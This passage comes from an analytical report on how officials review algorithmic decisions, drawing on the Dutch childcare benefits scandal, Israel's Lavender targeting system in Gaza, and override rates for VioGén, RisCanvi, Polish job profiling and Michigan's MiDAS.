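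Officials then asked for data on every parent connected with the tip. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reproduces one request, which covers each parent's nationalities, date of immigration, income, children, benefit payments and bank accounts. Staff summarised the nationalities in a table because they thought a group of people from the same background might point to organised fraud. The officials had plenty of information about the parents but lacked a good reason to suspect most of them.

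Toeslagen also used nationality in cruder ways. In July 2013 it ordered a monthly list of all applicants by nationality, so that staff could spot a sudden rise in claims from one group. In two investigations, staff retrieved the records of everyone with a particular nationality. Amnesty International describes a case in which a warning about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. The investigation may have been a search of their data rather than a full review of every family, but a parent's nationality was still enough to include them in a fraud inquiry.

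The model had only a small part in this. The tax authority told the data protection authority that CAF sometimes looked up risk scores to learn more about a tip but did not use them to choose its cases. But according to the later *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, the team that assessed reports of abuse and helped decide whether to open a CAF investigation also received the scores. The scores could therefore have influenced some decisions to investigate, though people made those decisions and wrote the searches.

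In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported that Toeslagen had been disproportionately harsh in its approach to 232 families it had pursued in one of these investigations. A few months earlier, in March, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at Toeslagen, had told her managers in a memo that Toeslagen had acted wrongly towards the parents in that investigation and should compensate them. They did not follow her advice, and parliament learned of the memo only in 2020.

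Palmen understood the law and had looked at how a whole group was treated, which few reviewers of single applications could do, but she could only advise. Her warning also shows that managers had been told of the problem by March 2017. In December 2024 she became the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents.

### Fraud labels and the FSV blacklist

Someone who owed Toeslagen money could normally ask to repay it in instalments. Toeslagen refused this to parents it had labelled as acting with "intent or gross negligence". According to Amnesty International, Toeslagen automatically gave this label to supposed fraudsters who had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000 in total. Nobody checked whether they had meant to deceive. The thresholds were meant to speed up thousands of decisions on payment plans.

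A person could have applied this rule by hand, without a self-learning model. It removed the judgement that most needed a human, which was whether a parent had cheated or made a mistake. The *Data-analyse* records this label after 3,085 of the 26,054 reviews and fines after only 136.

The tax authority also kept a database of suspected fraud called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), which became known as its blacklist. It listed about 270,000 people. Several departments could add or change entries, and they applied different standards. Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe write in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* that caseworkers could not tell who had recorded a suspicion or what anyone had done about it. They draw on an investigation of the FSV by the accountancy firm PwC.

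They describe a separate monitoring list, on which people stayed for an average of 4.8 years. Any new signal about someone on the list went to a caseworker for a personal check, and the tax authority used data from the list to train and test its risk models until 2019. People under suspicion were therefore checked more often, which gave officials more chances to find errors or make errors of their own.

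PwC's investigation also found that staff had misread a computer record. Officials marked some cases "1x1" to show that they needed further assessment. Staff at the national debt collection centre believed that the mark meant proven fraud, so they refused those people a personal payment plan, although they had the authority to grant one. A conversation between the two offices could have corrected the misunderstanding.

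Enbergs and colleagues present their work as demonstrating a method for analysing safety, and their facts about the lists come from PwC. Their account is therefore better evidence of how the faults combined than of how many families each one harmed.

### How far the algorithm was to blame

Bouwmeester writes that the tax authority's anti-fraud policy was "based on a risk-detection algorithm" and wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate fraudsters. Many summaries of the affair say much the same. The claim has some basis, since the model put poor families and people without Dutch nationality under disproportionate scrutiny, and even a small error could then cost them thousands of euros.

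But the dates and numbers contradict the claim if it means that the model caused most of the harm. DutchNews.nl dates the wrongful stops and repayments to between 2004 and 2019, and Toeslagen did not start using the model until 2013. By mid-2021, according to Amnesty, 19,000 parents had already received at least €30,000 each in compensation. The ministry later counted only 4,451 officially recognised victims among the people whose childcare applications the model had selected. That is less than a quarter of 19,000, and the total number of recognised victims can only have grown by then.

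This estimate leaves out 2013, for which the data are incomplete, and parents whom the model harmed indirectly after Toeslagen passed their scores to other teams. It may also count too many parents, because a group investigation rather than the model may have harmed some of the 4,451. The share is therefore rough, but the errors would have to be very large for the model to be responsible for most of the affair.

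The model did much to determine who came under suspicion, while the law and the people applying it largely determined what happened to them afterwards. If Toeslagen had chosen applications at random but kept the all-or-nothing rule, its officials would still have ruined families over small errors, though fewer of those families would have been poor or foreign. If it had kept the model but made parents repay only what they had not been entitled to, most small errors would have led to small debts, but the discrimination and delays would have remained.

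Amnesty acknowledges in its report that the model was a small but important part of the affair and that not all of the harm came from the discrimination it describes. As a remedy, better explanations of the score would have helped officials recognise a weak reason for selecting someone, but would not have allowed them to excuse a missing signature.

### What the inquiries could establish

The data protection authority had legal powers to demand documents, but the tax authority gave it wrong information. In July 2017 the tax authority stated in writing that it held no data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. The director of Toeslagen conceded in April 2019 that this had been incorrect or incomplete. In January 2020 Toeslagen's systems still recorded a second nationality for 110,000 Dutch citizens, of whom 3,400 had applied for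 childcare benefit. The data protection authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said that the tax authority had misled his investigators several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

The inspectors' findings about the scorecards are strong because they saw the documents themselves. Those documents go back only to March 2016. The only evidence that nationality was used before then is the tax authority's own statement, but the authority had no obvious reason to admit to a longer period of discrimination than the documents showed. The monthly searches by nationality are harder to reconstruct because an employee had deleted them, citing privacy rules. One result survived in another employee's files.

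The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its handling of nationality, as Computable reports, and a further €3.7 million in 2022 over the FSV. The data protection authority has since issued general guidance on human intervention in automated decisions, but its 2020 investigation was about nationality and did not test how well officials reviewed applications.

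In July 2020, Parliament appointed its first committee to examine the wider causes. The committee questioned officials and ministers in public hearings. Some of the witnesses had reputations to protect, as in the Robodebt inquiry. In December the committee concluded that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

The second committee, led by MP Michiel van Nispen, examined fraud policy over a longer period and published a report of about 500 pages in February 2024. The committee blamed all the main state institutions, including parliament, which had passed harsh laws and failed to correct them. It also found that politicians and journalists had encouraged each other to demand tougher action, and that the press had exaggerated the Bulgarian fraud. These findings make it hard to blame the affair on just a few officials or one program.

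According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023), the ministry hired PwC in 2022 to find out whether Toeslagen had used the model for anything besides choosing applications to review. The ministry had already found that until July 2020, months after the last monthly run, staff used old scores to help select addresses for inspection by joint intervention teams. Nobody can say exactly how widely Toeslagen shared the scores, because it did not consistently record its decisions to do so.

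The records contain the least information about the officials themselves. They show how often a review ended in a cut, but not how often the cut was right, or how often an official wanted to spare a parent but felt unable to. They also omit the number of errors officials found in randomly chosen applications, which is needed to judge how much better than chance the model was at finding errors. The proportion of parents whom officials cleared is not strictly an override rate, because the model never recommended stopping anyone's benefit.

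After the first committee's report, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. The repayment scheme soon had problems, including poor cooperation between agencies, changing political demands and a procedure so complex that some thought it nearly unworkable. In February 2024, thousands of people were still waiting for compensation.

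## Insider testimony and army denials: approval of AI-generated targets in Gaza

*Lavender*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, gives the fullest account of how Israeli officers approved AI-generated targets. +972 Magazine and its sister publication, Local Call, published it on 3 April 2024. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. All six were anonymous, and the army denies much of what they said.

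In earlier wars, an officer who wanted permission to kill someone at home had to check the evidence that the target was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, then find out where he lived and when he was there. Intelligence staff could do this for a few dozen people. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the sources said, the army made members of the military wing of any rank targets. That meant tens of thousands of people, and the army had not routinely tracked the junior ones.

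### The three systems

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses might raise someone's score.

Human Rights Watch (2024) studied a February 2023 presentation in which an officer of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence division, described a tool "for finding new terrorists". The organisation believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, developers give the algorithm data on people the army already considers militants and on a much larger group it has not classified. The algorithm finds characteristics common in the first group and scores people in the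 second by how closely they resemble the first.

The second group contains civilians as well as undiscovered militants, so most people's scores cannot be checked against a confirmed answer. People may also resemble militants for innocent reasons. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because they communicated in similar ways to militants. One source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the training data included civil defence workers among the "Hamas operatives". This would have made such errors more likely.

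*Expedient or Reckless* (2024), by the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott, instead describes Lavender as a tool that finds people who match attributes chosen by its human designers. The presentation is better evidence because it came from an officer responsible for such tools. The difference matters because a reviewer can read and question a written rule but may be unable to tell why a learned pattern gave someone a high score.

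The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. According to Human Rights Watch, these include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian structures that the army attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. In an investigation from the war's fourteenth month, the Washington Post describes the Gospel more broadly, as software that combines the results of hundreds of algorithms for analysts to search. Aviv Kohavi, a former army chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day.

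"Where's Daddy" tracks the phones of people the army has already marked and alerts an officer when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm how it works in detail.

### From a score to a strike

The table follows the path that Abraham's sources described for suspected junior militants in the first weeks of the war.

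| Stage | What the software did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Learned the characteristics of known militants | Whom to count as a Hamas operative |
| Scoring | Rated almost everyone in Gaza | What score made someone a potential target |
| Identity check | Supplied the name | Whether the person was male |
| Tracking | Reported when the person came home | Whose names to enter, and whether to mark the house |
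| Civilian harm | Estimated how many people were in the building | How many civilian deaths to allow, and whether the estimate was within the limit |
| Choice of weapon | No role reported | Which bomb to use, normally an unguided one |
| Strike | No role reported | When to bomb, and whether to check again that the target was there |

People made decisions at every stage, but the most consequential ones covered thousands of names at once. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that when too few people had a high enough score, the army attacked at a lower threshold. Another source said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of strikes had fallen. He later thought this was a serious decision and said nobody senior had made it. A relatively junior officer could thus expose that many people to attack, while B. described no comparable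 power to remove a man from the list.

Two sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. said the limit fell to five after the first week, which made it hard to attack when a whole family was at home, and then rose again. These limits left officers little to weigh in each case.

The estimate of civilians present could also mislead the officer. The software started with the number of people who had lived in a building before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left. If that share was half, the software counted five people in a house that had held ten, even if relatives had moved in and twenty were sleeping there. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

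Human Rights Watch found population figures for 620 blocks of Gaza that the army had apparently put online by mistake. The figures matched a ten-year-old census, but Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the army used them for. The Washington Post's sources said the population estimates also drew on drone footage and phone signals, so the method may have been better at some times than others.

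Other deaths resulted from delay. One source described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved his family elsewhere by the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were inside. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a family home when the intended target was absent. To prevent these deaths, the army needed to check shortly before the strike that the target was still there. A more careful check of his identity would not have prevented them.

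### Twenty seconds

At first, the army used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

B. said that he spent 20 seconds on each target at this stage and checked dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". His task was to confirm that the target was a man, because the military wings have no women and a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said that it does not take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's, which suggests that he listened to a recording or an intercepted call.

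Checking the target's sex could catch a misidentification only when the person was female. If a militant had given his phone to his wife, the officer would hear a woman and reject the target, but if he had given it to his son or brother, the officer would hear a man and approve. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind.

B.'s approval was still subject to the assessment of civilian harm, so the 20 seconds covered only whether the person was a proper target. Later reports broadened the claim. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* attributes the 20 seconds to "intelligence officers", and the London Review of Books writes that commanders had as little as twenty seconds to approve a bombing. In the original investigation, the figure is one officer's estimate of his own work, though other sources supported the wider claim that checking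 the target's sex was the only supervision required.

If B.'s account is accurate, he was a case reviewer whose review was nominal. He may have had access to the information he needed, since The Washington Post reports that an analyst could open the material behind a prediction with a double click. But no one had instructed B. to do so, and he said that superiors shouted at the officers to bring more targets. It is less clear whether he had the authority to reject a target. The sources said they were in effect told to treat Lavender's judgement as an order, but none described trying and failing to reject a man. The Dutch civil servants knew even less about why the model had chosen a file, but they still cleared thousands of parents because they had to check each application against the law.

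Human Rights Watch notes that the laws of war presume a person is a civilian, while a system like Lavender creates a presumption that he is a target. Under the procedure B. described, a man on the list stayed there by default, and the only check could not remove him.

Some of the sources defended the arrangement. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone there had lost someone on 7 October. Another source argued that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant, so an army must accept some mistakes. A grieving officer may indeed be a poor judge of whom to kill, but a second check would only have let officers remove people from Lavender's list, so even a vengeful officer could not have used it to add anyone. The argument about time depends on how long proper checks would have taken.

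### What 37,000 names would mean

Four of the sources said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. B. described this as a peak, because the number changed with the threshold. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take one officer about 206 hours, or ten officers less than 21 hours each.

If "dozens" meant 50 names, B. spent under 17 minutes a day on them. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the army's target centre early in the war. If a third of them had been on duty at any time and had done nothing else, they could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names in just over 15 days. They had other work, including checking the Gospel's proposals, so the checks would have taken longer. Even so, spending several minutes on each name looks feasible, which suggests that the army chose speed and was not forced into it.

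If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, 10 per cent of 37,000, or 3,700 people, were wrongly marked. The sample leaves some uncertainty even if the staff judged every case correctly. Abraham does not give its exact size, but for a random sample of 300 the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 300) ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4 percentage points. The true rate could then plausibly lie between 6.6 and 13.4 per cent, which is roughly 2,400 to 5,000 names.

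The changing threshold is a bigger problem, because a sample taken at one threshold is a poor guide to errors among the people a lower one would add. Suppose that a high threshold marks 27,000 people, 10 per cent of them wrongly, and a lower one adds 10,000 more, half of them wrongly. The list now has 7,700 errors, or 21 per cent. These figures are invented, but B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to mark civil defence staff and police officers.

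It is also unclear what the staff counted as correct. Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting, so a police officer could be affiliated with it without belonging to its military wing. Abraham describes the sample as a test of affiliation, but he also writes that the other 10 per cent were not in the military wing. If the staff counted police officers as correct, more than 10 per cent of the people marked were outside the military wing. On the other hand, they may have counted some real militants as errors because they found too little evidence about them.

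The army had to approve a person Lavender marked before attacking them, and it did not attack everyone it approved. The sources did not say how many of the 37,000 people the army approved or attacked, although B. said that it "took out thousands". According to Gaza's health ministry, Israel killed about 15,000 Palestinians in the first six weeks of the war. Even if Lavender had marked all of them, more than half of the people on a list of 37,000 would have survived that period. The estimate of 3,700 errors therefore counts people marked by mistake, not people killed by mistake. The army may never have attacked many of them, but a strike on one of them could have killed his whole family.

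### The army's account

Fortune (2024) reports that +972 also shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has published its full reply to the Guardian, in which it denies using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. The IDF says the "system" is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack.

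The army says its information systems only assist analysts. Its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's own further restrictions. The army also says it assesses the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target, and does not strike when the harm would be excessive. Commanders make this assessment based on what they know before the strike, and the army considers it wrong to judge them by the result. It rejects "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

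In its reply, the army also says that it chooses munitions to suit the target and its surroundings, that most are precision-guided, and that trained pilots can drop unguided bombs accurately. It accuses Hamas of placing fighters and weapons among civilians. Abraham's sources partly agreed with this accusation, but said that the army also chose to bomb suspected militants in homes where no military activity was taking place.

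In its statement to Abraham, the army called the systems "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination", meaning establishing that someone is a lawful target. It told The Washington Post that the tools had reduced harm to civilians and made a human-led process more accurate. An intelligence official added that an officer must sign off on every recommendation.

The insiders' accounts support the army's statement that Lavender's output was not a final list, since they also described further steps. The army's claim about accuracy is plausible when an analyst uses the tool alongside other evidence. If officers used Lavender in place of that evidence, as the insiders say, it could have made the whole process less accurate.

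The army's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist is hard to believe. The Unit 8200 officer said in his presentation that his team ranked people and chose a threshold. The army may mean that the database is separate from the scoring tool, but its denial covers any such system. In November 2023, the army acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", in a statement quoted by the AI Incident Database. The officer also said in his presentation that people make the final decisions, which supports the army on that point.

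On human review, the army's reply mostly describes what its directives require. Elliott points out that it does not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. An officer could listen to a voice, move on, and still comply with a directive that demands an independent examination, if his superiors accept that as an examination. The Robodebt and Dutch records show similar gaps between the official account of a process and how staff carried it out, but in those cases investigators could obtain internal files.

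### Attempts to reconcile the accounts

Elliott thinks both sides may be right. The army describes what it designed the tools to do, and the insiders describe how officers used them after 7 October. He cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who say the tools' suggestions are only a preliminary step before lawyers and more senior intelligence officers analyse them in a "target room". Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, says these reviewers sometimes reject a target and send it back.

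This would be a real review, with the authority and skill that B.'s check lacked. But Mimran's claim, as Elliott reports it, does not establish how often such rejections happened, or whether target rooms were used for junior militants at all in the autumn of 2023.

Elliott doubts that the lawyers could have kept up. The army announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of bombing, or 36 an hour, and he generously estimates that ten lawyers were on duty at a time. Each lawyer would then have had nearly 17 minutes per target, short for a decision to bomb a building but 50 times as long as B.'s check. The army had also approved some of the targets before the war. By the sources' dates, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists only after those 100 hours, so the figures are evidence of general haste, not of how officers treated Lavender's names.

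A former military lawyer named Cox replied to Elliott beneath the article, arguing that many target files never need a lawyer, especially in a large war, because commanders and their staff learn to apply the rules themselves. He also said that in thousands of reviews he had often noticed problems a non-specialist would have missed, and that his objections had several times prevented civilian deaths. This is his own assessment, but if it is right, a skilled reviewer with time to read the file can save lives, and an army that only checks the target's sex gives up that protection.

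The Washington Post's findings suggest that practice may also have varied. Its sources said that analysts originally needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction by Lavender, but that the requirement fell to one at the start of the war. In some cases in the army's Gaza division, poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirming the prediction at all. Checking a target could take from three minutes to five hours. Another person said that at certain times the target only had to be male.

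*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, Noah Sylvia's analysis for the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that procedures are believed to differ between sectors and commanders. One of Abraham's sources said the target's rank also mattered, because an officer's time was worth spending on a senior commander but not on a junior militant.

The accounts conflict less if the army and the insiders are describing different targets. An analyst who spent five hours on a senior commander may have followed the directives closely, while B. approved a junior militant as a target after hearing his voice. But this does not fully vindicate the army, which says its analysts must examine every target independently.

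### How strong the testimony is

Several things make the insiders credible. They agreed on the main points, and B. incriminated himself by admitting that he had approved people for bombing without examining the evidence against them. They were not all hostile to the system, since B. and at least one other source defended relying on it. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people and obtained documents, and its finding about the sex check matches Abraham's.

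The London Review of Books published further interviews with intelligence veterans. One, using the name David, said his surveillance unit became a targeting unit when the war began and that his superiors "lowered their standards" to show success. He did not describe the 20-second check, so his account supports the claims of pressure and haste but not that figure.

The testimony also has weaknesses. Describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel, so the sources had good reason to stay anonymous, but their anonymity means nobody can check whether some of them spoke to more than one publication. The Washington Post's account may therefore be less independent than it appears. An officer who calls himself a stamp also plays down his own responsibility. Cox fairly warns that anonymous sources may be biased or know only part of the story, but this does not explain why several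 of them would describe the same unusual check.

The insiders' dates do not fit together well. Abraham's sources said the army authorised wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. But one of them, E., said mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. Another said the army began tracking everyone on the list a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. E. may have seen only one unit's work, or someone may have misremembered. Until someone resolves this, no one can say how long officers used the 20-second procedure or how many strikes resulted.

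Sylvia says that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. According to RUSI's *Gaza civilian deaths test Israel's AI precision claims* (2024), Sylvia had thought before Abraham's report that people would still need to check every output and that the army was unlikely to use AI with so much autonomy.

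Sylvia now thinks that the high number of strikes supports the claim that people did not thoroughly analyse each target. He suggests that the likely reasons are pressure, fatigue and automation bias, which researchers have also studied in military settings. The number of strikes is weak evidence by itself, because the army had prepared many targets before the war and had hundreds of people working on new ones.

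The claim that some officers checked little more than a target's sex has fairly good support, because two investigations reported it and the army has answered mainly by citing its directives. The figure of 20 seconds is less certain, because it is B.'s estimate, from memory, of how long he usually took, and he may have worked faster or slower than his colleagues. That makes it weaker evidence than the warning Colleen Taylor wrote while working on Robodebt.

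### Records that could settle the dispute

The army's computers may have recorded when an officer opened each name, which intelligence files the officer looked at, and when the officer approved or rejected the target. The rejections would be the most useful of these records. If B. is right, officers checking junior militants in those weeks rejected women and almost no men. If analysts examined each target independently, they should also have rejected some men and written down why. The time spent on each name would be harder to interpret, since an officer can leave a file open while doing something else, or decide quickly because the evidence is strong.

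Investigators would also need the order that allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists, the results of the sample and the rules for judging it, and each day's threshold. A register matching names to strikes would show how many of the 37,000 people the army approved as targets and attacked. According to The Washington Post, South Africa's genocide case against Israel in The Hague includes the question of whether software made crucial targeting decisions, so judges may have reason to ask for such records.

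Some of the evidence may not exist. Abraham's sources said the army stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior militants, so its files may not show how often it hit the wrong person. Sylvia thinks outsiders could verify the deaths in particular strikes fairly easily from journalists' reports and health ministry records, but these often would not show whether a dead man had been a militant. The internal reports may not help much either. A former senior official told The Washington Post that reports to commanders did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from those of human sources, and that even the person writing a report may not have known the difference.

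## Administrative statistics: how often officials overrule a system

An agency that records both the system's output and the official's final decision can calculate the override rate, which is the share of outputs that officials change. A low override rate means little without the system's error rate, though critics of automated decisions often treat it as proof that review is nominal.

### What the rate can reveal

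Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, h the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. The override rate r is then

r = e × h + (1 − e) × f.

A low override rate does not by itself show how well reviewers catch errors. If a system produces 1,000 outputs and reviewers change five, the rate is 0.5 per cent. If 100 of the outputs were wrong, the reviewers caught at most 5 per cent of the errors. If only five were wrong, the reviewers may have corrected all of them, or they may have changed five correct outputs and missed every error.

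A high rate of overruling can also be misleading. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong and the reviewers change 100 at random. On average, they will fix ten errors and make 90 correct outputs wrong, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 180.

The share of a system's errors that reviewers caught cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate, but outsiders rarely know the error rate. When the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports asked dozens of European cities about the models they use to detect welfare fraud, only Rotterdam handed over its model, code and technical documents. In its own evaluation, Rotterdam had found the model just 50 per cent more accurate than choosing people at random.

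The formula works best when each output is plainly right or wrong, as a debt usually is. A risk score only estimates how likely an event is. If a system rates a prisoner as low-risk and he reoffends, the rating may still have been reasonable, because a few low-risk prisoners do reoffend. For such systems, e depends on what one chooses to count as an error.

### Poland: profiles that job centres disliked

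In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk asked each person a set of questions, and a computer program scored the answers and chose the profile, which determined what help the person could apply for. According to HIIG, an internet and society research institute in Berlin, 2 per cent of people received the first profile, 65 per cent the second and 33 per cent the third. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to receive the third, which reduced their chances of getting help.

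Clerks reportedly changed fewer than 1 per cent of the profiles, but this figure is unconfirmed. HIIG reports that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category, which would help explain a low rate.

In the government's own evaluation, as AlgorithmWatch reports, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed, so trust in the program would not explain the low override rate well. These opinions concern the scheme as a whole and do not show how many individual profiles clerks thought were wrong. Still, a low override rate should not be read as agreement or automation bias, because a clerk may reject a system's logic and leave its output alone when changing it is too much trouble.

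### VioGén: scores that the police can only raise

VioGén is the Spanish interior ministry's system for protecting women who report violence by a partner or former partner. A police officer marks each of 35 risk indicators on a form as present or absent. The computer adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determines the police protection the woman receives.

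*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the Spanish algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, says that officers may raise the risk level the system assigns but never lower it, and that they leave it unchanged in 95 per cent of cases. Eticas takes the figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also cites a 2014 study for it, so the two reports probably rely on a single source. Elsewhere Eticas writes that 95 per cent of officers left the score unchanged. That is a different claim, because if officers handle many cases each, nearly all of them could have raised a score at some point even if 95 per cent of scores were left unchanged.

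Because officers may not lower scores, the override rate can understate how many scores are wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scores are too low and another 100 are too high. An officer who caught every error would raise the first 100 but could not lower the others, so the override rate would be 10 per cent even though 20 per cent of the scores were wrong.

*La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book about VioGén, helps explain why the system errs on the side of caution. It argues that a false alarm does not necessarily harm the accused man's rights, because many of the measures focus on protecting the woman, whereas a high rate of missed danger among women rated low-risk is unacceptable. The book also cites research suggesting that too much intervention in low-risk cases can backfire, so an excessive score may do harm too.

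Raising a risk score gives the police more work. They must reassess a low-risk case every 60 days, a medium-risk case every 30 days and a high-risk case within seven days. Moving a woman from medium to high risk therefore more than quadruples the number of reassessments and commits other officers to stronger protection. Eticas cites a 2020 observation that officers relied on the computer more when the pandemic increased their workload, but it has no data on how this affected the women.

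The rate also doesn't capture any influence officers have before the computer calculates the score. An officer who believes a woman is in danger could mark a doubtful indicator as present, which would raise the score without being recorded as an override. An officer who thinks she is exaggerating could mark it as absent, getting round the ban on lowering scores.

Eticas concludes that officers are delegating their agency to the system. Martínez Cristóbal, a Spanish legal scholar, argues that automation bias has led professionals using VioGén and RisCanvi, the system used in Catalan prisons, to disregard their own judgement. They may be right, but officers who considered each case carefully and agreed with the computer could also have produced the 95 per cent figure. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing how often the score was too low. *An algorithm told police she was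 safe then her husband killed her* (The Star, 2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that the government has not released comprehensive data on VioGén's effectiveness and has refused an outside audit.

Even full records of later attacks would not settle the question. If the police protect a woman because of a high score and nobody attacks her, the score may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. The figure is also old. Spain changed the form and its weights in 2019, and *Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (Spain in English) reports a further overhaul since.

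### RisCanvi: an official's estimate of agreement

Prisons in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, attack others in prison, harm himself or fail to return from leave. Psychologists, social workers and other staff interview the prisoner every six months and enter their findings. The program then rates each risk as low, medium or high, and about 100 staff called validators decide whether the ratings fit the information their colleagues entered. The ratings inform decisions about leave, transfers and parole.

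AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, as saying that the validators' rating matches the program's "in 95% of cases, if not more". This is an estimate from an interview, not a published count, and it does not separate the ratings that validators raised from those they lowered. The article describes no penalty or extra paperwork for disagreeing. Validators may still fear being blamed if they lower a prisoner's rating and the prisoner then commits a crime, whereas they can cite the program's rating in their defense if they accepted it.

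According to an official report from 2014, RisCanvi had rated 77 of every 100 prisoners who went on to reoffend as medium- or high-risk (a sensitivity of 77 per cent), and 57 of every 100 who did not reoffend as low-risk (a specificity of 57 per cent). AlgorithmWatch wrongly describes the first figure as the share of higher-risk prisoners who reoffended. A researcher later calculated that 82 per cent of the program's predictions of reoffending were wrong.

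These figures imply that about 109 of every 1,000 prisoners reoffended. The program would have rated 467 of the 1,000 as medium- or high-risk, of whom 84 reoffended, and 533 as low-risk, of whom 25 did. If medium- or high-risk prisoners who did not reoffend count as false alarms and low-risk prisoners who did count as misses, the program made 383 false alarms and 25 misses, or 408 errors. If validators changed 5 per cent of the ratings, or 50, they could have corrected at most 12 per cent of these errors.

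Treating all 383 "false alarms" as the validators' mistakes holds them to an impossible standard, because even a validator who knew everything in the file could not have picked them all out. Prisoners with a higher rating reoffended about four times as often as the rest, so many of the false alarms were probably reasonable warnings about people who then did not reoffend. The error figures are also for an earlier version of RisCanvi than the one Camps was describing.

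It would be more useful to know what validators do where the program has a known weakness. The audit firm Dribia examined the justice department's data for 2015 to 2020. According to Euronews (2024), it found no serious discriminatory bias by age, gender or nationality, but found that the program underestimated the risk that young people and women would harm themselves. If validators raised many of those ratings, they were adding information missing from the program's ratings. An overall agreement rate of 95 per cent is possible whether validators handled these prisoners' ratings well or badly.

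An override rate also leaves out people who have no valid score. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022. At the time, 5,785 of them had no valid assessment for a validator to correct, because staff had not carried one out or the six-month validity period had expired.

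### Michigan: accusations examined a second time

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency is one of the few agencies that have reviewed a large number of their decisions and published how many they reversed. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for signs of fraud in unemployment benefit claims. The *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes how it worked. When an employer's records conflicted with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who did not reply within 10 or 14 days were found guilty of fraud by default. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant had indicated that the mistake was not deliberate. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment.

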